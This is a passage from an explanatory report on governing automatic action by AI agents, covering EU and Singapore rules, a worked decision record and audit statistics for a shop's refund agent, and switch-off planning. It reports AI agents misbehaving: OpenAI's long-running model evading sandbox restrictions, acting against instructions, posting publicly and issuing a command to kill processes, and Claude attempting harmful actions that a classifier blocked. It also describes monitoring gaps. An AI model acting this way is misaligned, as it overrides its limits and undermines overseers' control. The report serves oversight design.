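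The case for a regulator is strongest when an agent's actions affect people outside the transaction. Patients whose prescriptions an agent renews can't inspect its error rate, so Utah's officials agree on conditions with the company beforehand. But a regulator can't review every software setting, and a two-month approval process would have been too slow to catch either of Anthropic's changes to unattended runs. A regulator can more usefully decide which kinds of action need outside permission and what evidence a company must produce.

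Bengio and colleagues find that developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for agents, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This suggests that the people involved lacked incentives more than techniques, which is a reason to give the decision to turn automatic action on to someone who will bear the loss.

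These arguments support making automatic action harder to turn on than to turn off. One named person in the organisation that would bear most of any loss should decide whether to turn it on, using the developer's evidence and the organisation's own tests. Users, administrators, developers and regulators should each be able to keep it off or turn it off within their own area. If the people likely to be harmed are outside the organisation, an independent evaluator or a regulator should also have to agree to turning it on.

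By this rule, Anthropic's default is easier to defend for a person working alone on their own files than for a large company. A solo user who never opens the settings is probably close to the average user in Anthropic's comparison, and would suffer most of the harm themselves. A company may fail to respond only because an email reached the wrong administrator. The Enterprise setting in Cowork, which stays off until someone turns it on, handles that case better than the current default in Claude Code.

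### What the law asks for

European law bases its rules on human oversight mainly on what a system is used for, so the same agent can fall under different rules in different jobs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a high-risk system with some automatic actions could still comply.

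The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Separate checks matter because a second person who only countersigns may repeat the first person's mistake.

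Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to requiring a named decision-maker, but the article doesn't say who may turn automatic action on. Assigning oversight to a clerk who has 2,000 refunds to approve and no time to read them would be a poor way to comply, since the article requires support as well as authority.

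These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. European regulators say in their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and must come from someone able to change the decision. A decision that someone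 approves in two seconds may therefore still count as solely automated.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and access before deployment and define the points at which a person must approve its actions. The framework covers ordinary business agents as well as high-risk ones, but it is voluntary. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation opened a consultation on the security of AI agents the same month, but the consultation creates no legal duty to install an approval gate.

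| | Agent that edits code | Agent that ranks job applicants | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Usually no | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually no |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually no | Yes, if it rejects people without meaningful review | Unlikely for small payments; possible if it refuses a large claim |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, as voluntary guidance | Yes, as voluntary guidance | Yes, as voluntary guidance |

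Ordinary liability fills part of the gap. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot gave a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A shop should likewise expect to be held responsible for what its refund agent tells customers, even if another company built the model.

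For most coding and office agents, these rules leave the decision to the organisation. It can turn automatic action on without asking a regulator, but it may later have to explain the decision to a customer, an insurer or a court.

### A decision record for the refund agent

Writing a record makes that explanation easier and forces the owner to settle a few questions before turning the switch on. The record below covers only the small group of randomly chosen refunds. The names and results are invented.

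| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Turn on automatic payment for one qualifying order in twenty, about 90 a week |
| Scope | Refunds of up to $50, to the original card, for orders with an open complaint; one automatic refund per order |
| Outside the scope | Refusing a claim, refunding customers who haven't complained, and any other payment; a clerk decides these |
| Versions covered | The model, agent instructions, returns policy and harness rules in use on January 4, 2027 |
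| Evidence | Shadow run: 6 wrong refunds in 3,000, with a 95% upper bound of 0.39% against a pass mark of 0.5% set beforehand. Automated reviewer: caught 45 of 46 known wrong refunds and stopped 25 of 2,500 correct ones |
| Known gaps | No Christmas rush and no change in the returns policy during the test; outside testers found one way to claim twice for the same lamp, which the shop has fixed and retested |
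| Named owner | Ana Ruiz, who owns the shop and bears the losses. Only she can turn the switch on |
| Who may object | Any clerk, the bookkeeper or the software supplier can turn it off at once without her permission. A customer can ask for a person to review any decision |
| Start and expiry | January 11 to March 7, 2027. The switch then turns itself off |
| Conditions for switching off | Any payment to a different card, any successful attack, two wrong refunds with the same cause, four wrong refunds in total, or a change to any version listed above |

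The scope lets the agent approve payments but not refuse them. A wrong payment costs the shop at most $50, and the owner has agreed to that risk. A customer who is wrongly refused has not agreed to any risk, and may not know that the complaint never reached a person. Leaving refusals to the clerk also keeps the agent from making the decisions most likely to raise a question under Article 22.

The expiry date means automatic refunds continue only if Ana agrees to renew them. After eight weeks, a clerk will have checked about 700 automatic refunds, and Ana has to read the results and sign a new record before the agent can pay any more automatically. If she forgets, refunds go back to waiting for approval. Without the date, a trial on 90 refunds a week could continue for years because nobody reviewed it.

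The record also shows weaknesses in the shop's arrangement. Ana chose the pass mark, commissioned the tests and wants to save a clerk's wages, so she has much the same conflict of interest as a developer choosing its own default. Letting the clerks turn the switch off helps, but a clerk may hesitate to overrule the person who pays them. The bookkeeper, who sees the losses and has no stake in the project, would be a better person to confirm the error count before Ana signs again.

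## Monitoring automatic action and turning it off

Suppose the eight-week trial goes well, and Ana signs a new record that lets the agent pay every qualifying refund, about 1,800 a week. During the trial, a clerk checked each automatic payment afterwards. Checking all 1,800 would take 30 hours a week, nearly as long as approving every refund by hand, so Ana has to rely on logs and samples instead.

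### What to record

A bank statement would show Ana that $32 left the account, but not what the customer had claimed or why no clerk saw the payment. Ordinary security logs similarly record that a program started or a file changed, but not what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore has Codex log users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and the network requests it allowed or refused. When an alert flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent reads these entries, and the security team uses its analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need a response.

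A log should also record who or what made each decision. Anthropic's Claude Code logs have a field for this, with values for a configured rule, a hook and several kinds of user decision. Without this field, a refund that ran under a rule would look the same as one a clerk had reviewed.

Counting the entries shows how the system changes over time. For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues track measures of friction: how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it and which commands it flags most. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Figures like these show that people wait less, but the reviewer could also be missing more.

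Most of the counts that Ana could keep have both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

| What the shop counts | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed refunds | A faulty batch of lamps, or an agent that invents claims | Better lamps, or complaints that the agent fails to open |
| Share approved without a clerk | More small claims, or customers who have learned to claim just under $50 | More expensive claims, or a rule that has stopped working |
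| Denials by the automated reviewer | A worse agent, an attack or a stricter reviewer | A better agent, or a reviewer that misses more |
| Overrides, where a clerk pays a refund that the reviewer blocked | More false blocks, or clerks in a hurry | Fewer false blocks, or clerks who no longer read the denials |
| Reversals, where staff try to recover a payment | More wrong refunds, or closer checking | Fewer wrong refunds, or nobody checking |
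| Complaints | More mistakes, or more customers | Fewer mistakes, or customers who have given up |

Ana can often find the right explanation by comparing the number of denials with the number of wrong proposals the clerk finds. If denials double in the week the reviewer gets new instructions, but the clerk finds no more wrong proposals than before, the reviewer has probably become stricter.

Staff should read complaints as well as count them, because customers may describe faults that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find such faults from how users respond to an AI system. But complaints will reveal few overpayments.

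### Why blocked actions don't show how many got through

Anthropic gives three cases of auto mode stopping Claude inside the company: the report bound for a public code-sharing site, the mass process kill and the overly broad billing role. In each case, Claude then found a safer route or checked with the user. The cases are good evidence that an agent can attempt something seriously harmful during ordinary work and that the classifier can catch it. They don't show how often the classifier misses a harmful action, because a missed action appears in the log as a normal approval.

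Gusto's figure of denials in roughly 10% of sessions, which Vorwerck attributes to the team's own analysis, has the same limitation. One Gusto engineer says that when the classifier stopped him, there was a good reason. His remark is some evidence about false blocks, because users can judge the blocks they see, but he would have had no reason to notice an action it wrongly allowed.

Suppose the shop's automated reviewer blocks 18 wrong refunds in each of two weeks. In the first week, the agent proposes 20 wrong refunds, so two get through. In the second, the agent misreads a new returns policy and proposes 60, so 42 get through. The number of blocked refunds doesn't show this difference, so someone has to check refunds that the reviewer approved.

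### Checking 300 refunds a week

Ana asks the clerk to check 300 automatic refunds a week, chosen at random, which takes five hours at a minute each. By the formula used for the shadow run, the clerk has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of refunds are wrong, and a 78% chance if 0.5% are wrong. (The real chances are slightly higher, about 96% and 81%, because the clerk is sampling from only 1,800 refunds.)

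A single error is a poor reason to turn the switch off, because the clerk would find at least one in 45% of weeks even if the agent got only 0.2% of refunds wrong, well within Ana's limit of 0.5%. A week with no errors is also weak evidence that the agent is within the limit, since an agent right at the limit would have such a week about 22% of the time. Ana can do better by adding up four weeks of checks and turning the switch off if the clerk finds six errors in 1,200 refunds, a rate of 0.5%.

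| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 300 | Chance of six or more errors in 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 45% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 55% |
| 1% | 95% | 98% |

The four-week rule separates the good agent from the bad one much more clearly. Ana also doesn't have to wait for the four weeks to end before acting on it. If the agent suddenly starts getting 5% of refunds wrong, the first week's sample will contain about 15 errors. Over a year of four-week periods, even the good agent has a little under a 40% chance of triggering the rule at least once. That seems tolerable if a false alarm leads to a few days of manual review.

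These figures assume that the clerk recognises every wrong refund. If the clerk notices only half, an agent with a 1% error rate will appear to have a rate of 0.5%. The audit therefore needs more care than a quick approval, and the sample should include a few planted errors.

The sample should include payments that no automatic check has flagged. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system, announced by OpenAI in October 2026, that takes this approach. A fast first screen checks for worrying activity, and a random 5% of what it clears gets a closer review. That sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one missed case if the screen misses 100, but a one in 20 chance if it misses only one.

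Ana's audit is just as bad at catching rare events, since any one payment has only a one in six chance of being sampled. For mistakes she can't accept even once, such as a payment to a stranger's card, the harness has to check every refund.

### When to turn the switch off or narrow it

The trial's decision record listed conditions for turning off automatic action. Ana's new record needs a similar list, but some events affect only part of the agent's work.

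| Trigger | Example in the shop | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The error rate reaches the pass mark | Six wrong refunds among the last 1,200 checked | Turn automatic payment off until the shop finds the cause and retests the agent |
| One severe event | A payment to a stranger's card | Turn it off at once, before anyone knows the cause |
| A new model version | The supplier replaces the model that runs the agent | Keep the old version, or send refunds to a clerk, until the new one passes |
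| A new tool | The agent can now edit customer records | Hold the new tool's actions for approval, and check whether it affects refunds |
| A change in the work | The shop starts selling furniture | Send furniture refunds to a clerk and let the others continue |

A severe event doesn't need a statistical test. One payment to the wrong card proves that a safeguard has failed, because the harness should have made it impossible, even though it is only 0.06% of a week's automatic refunds, far below the pass mark. Nobody yet knows how many other payments the fault affects.

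Giving an agent a new tool can make an existing one more dangerous. The harness allows automatic refunds only to the original card, which it looks up in the shop's records. If the agent gains a tool that edits those records, it could change the card on record by mistake and then refund the wrong card. The refund would still pass the check, which was reliable before the agent could edit the records.

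Turning off automatic action for only some types of claim makes sense when the cause of the errors is known. If all six errors were in late-delivery claims because the agent misread one clause, Ana can send those claims to the clerk and let the agent keep handling broken lamps automatically. If she doesn't know the cause, she would be guessing which types to turn off, because with ten types of claim, two or more of six unrelated errors will often fall in the same type by chance.

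Some users have limited auto mode as a precaution. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured it not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand.

### Why a new model needs a new test

A test result depends on how the tested model behaves when blocked. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier models would stop at a sandbox restriction and return to the user, but a newer model, built to work on its own for very long periods, often kept trying. The restrictions had held in tests of models that gave up, so those tests were weak evidence that they would hold against the newer model.

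A more capable model can therefore cause new kinds of harm even if it makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose the shop's current agent leaves a complaint for the clerk when it can't find the order number. A more persistent agent searches by surname, finds another customer's lamp order and refunds it. The current agent's shadow run contained no such errors because that agent always stopped when it couldn't find the number.

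The automated reviewer's result may not carry over either. It caught 45 of 46 known wrong refunds, but those were mistakes by the old agent or the shop's staff. The reviewer may be worse at spotting a refund that is correct in every detail except that it belongs to somebody else.

Retesting can take less work than the first test. The shop still has 3,000 refunds from the shadow run, with the correct answers. It can run the new model on all of them without issuing any refunds, and the clerk has to check only the answers that don't match. If there are 30 of those, checking them takes half an hour instead of 50 hours. This will show whether the new model fails on cases the old one got right, but not how it handles kinds of cases the shop hasn't seen before. Ana should add fresh refunds, including some with missing or confusing details, and then start again with a small group.

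The same applies when the reviewer's model changes. The harness should store both model versions with every refund, so Ana can see whether a run of errors began with an update.

### What switching off has to do

Suppose Ana turns the switch off on a Tuesday afternoon. Forty refunds have automatic approval but haven't gone out, and three are already with the payment provider. The harness then has several jobs to do:

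1. Stop the queue. It cancels the 40 automatic approvals and creates a new proposal for each refund, which waits for a clerk. It records the reason as "automatic payment off", so that the agent doesn't tell 40 customers that the shop has refused their claims. Refunds that a clerk approved can still go out.
2. Settle the payments in progress. It asks the provider what happened to each of the three, as it would after a restart.
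3. Send new proposals to review, including any from other copies of the agent that started before the switch changed.
4. List the earlier payments that may share the fault, so that staff can check them.

These steps also have to happen quickly. In a September 2026 incident at OpenAI, monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI revised its procedures afterwards.

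At the shop's average pace, the agent would pay about 27 refunds in that time, worth up to $1,350. The harness should therefore turn the switch off after a severe event without waiting for someone to read an alert. Ana should also rehearse a manual switch-off and time it from the alert to the last payment.

Staff can undo some of the agent's actions, such as a note added to an order, but can only compensate for others, such as a wrong refund. If an email went to the wrong person, the shop can apologise, but the recipient has still read it. When OpenAI's long-running model posted something publicly against its instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen it and used its contents.

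An action that compensates for an earlier mistake is a new action and needs its own approval. If the agent could charge customers' cards without approval to recover wrong refunds, an error in the list of those refunds would lead it to charge people whose claims were valid.

### Having enough reviewers ready

Turning off automatic action sends a lot of work back to people at once. Driverless taxis had a similar problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the taxis to pull over and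 brought them back in waves.

According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause of the delays appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

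The taxis all needed help at once because the same power cut affected them all. A shop that staffs its review queue for an average week can be overwhelmed in the same way. Suppose Ana has reduced the clerk's refund work to 15 hours a week because most refunds no longer need approval. Once automatic refunds are turned off, all 2,000 refunds a week need review, which takes 33 hours. The clerk can review only 900, so 1,100 are left over every week and begin to expire unread under the three-day deadline.

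Ana should arrange the extra 18 hours of help before she needs it, perhaps with a former clerk or the bookkeeper. She can also extend the deadline and warn customers of a delay. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars more information about power cuts. That shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the car. If Ana raised the $50 limit to clear a backlog, she would be trusting the agent more just after it had failed.

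### How OpenAI withdrew a model and brought it back

OpenAI let staff use a long-running model under monitoring, after announcing that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During this limited use, the model got around restrictions and acted against instructions in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused internal access and later restored it. The company published an account of the incident in July 2026.

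The company made several changes before restoring access. It turned the failures into new tests and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained this model to retain them.

OpenAI also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. If the monitor detects that the model may be crossing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. In the shop, a simple rule could catch some of these cases. If a customer with six small orders received six refunds of $45, each within the limit, a weekly refund total for each address would show the $270.

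To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI says the ones they missed were all low-severity. OpenAI doesn't give the numbers. A replay also can't repeat the original events exactly, because the model may act differently each time.

The severity ratings are also somewhat doubtful. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, which timed out before it could run. OpenAI counts this as low severity, but another attempt might have succeeded, and a rating based on the possible damage would probably have been higher.

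OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on what the monitoring could detect. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit evaluators, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21, the day after the company published its account. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

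In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the outside commentator thezvi praised the company for taking the model offline and describing the problems openly. But thezvi doubted that monitoring could be a lasting solution for a model that works around its instructions whenever it can, and warned against patching one symptom after another. The objection is strong because new tests built from past failures may miss a failure with the same underlying cause. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions addresses one such cause, but it wouldn't help with a model that remembers an instruction and ignores it.

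By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. NDTV Profit reports that, for this traffic, an AI reviewer checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can last for hours, so harm could be complete before either check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.
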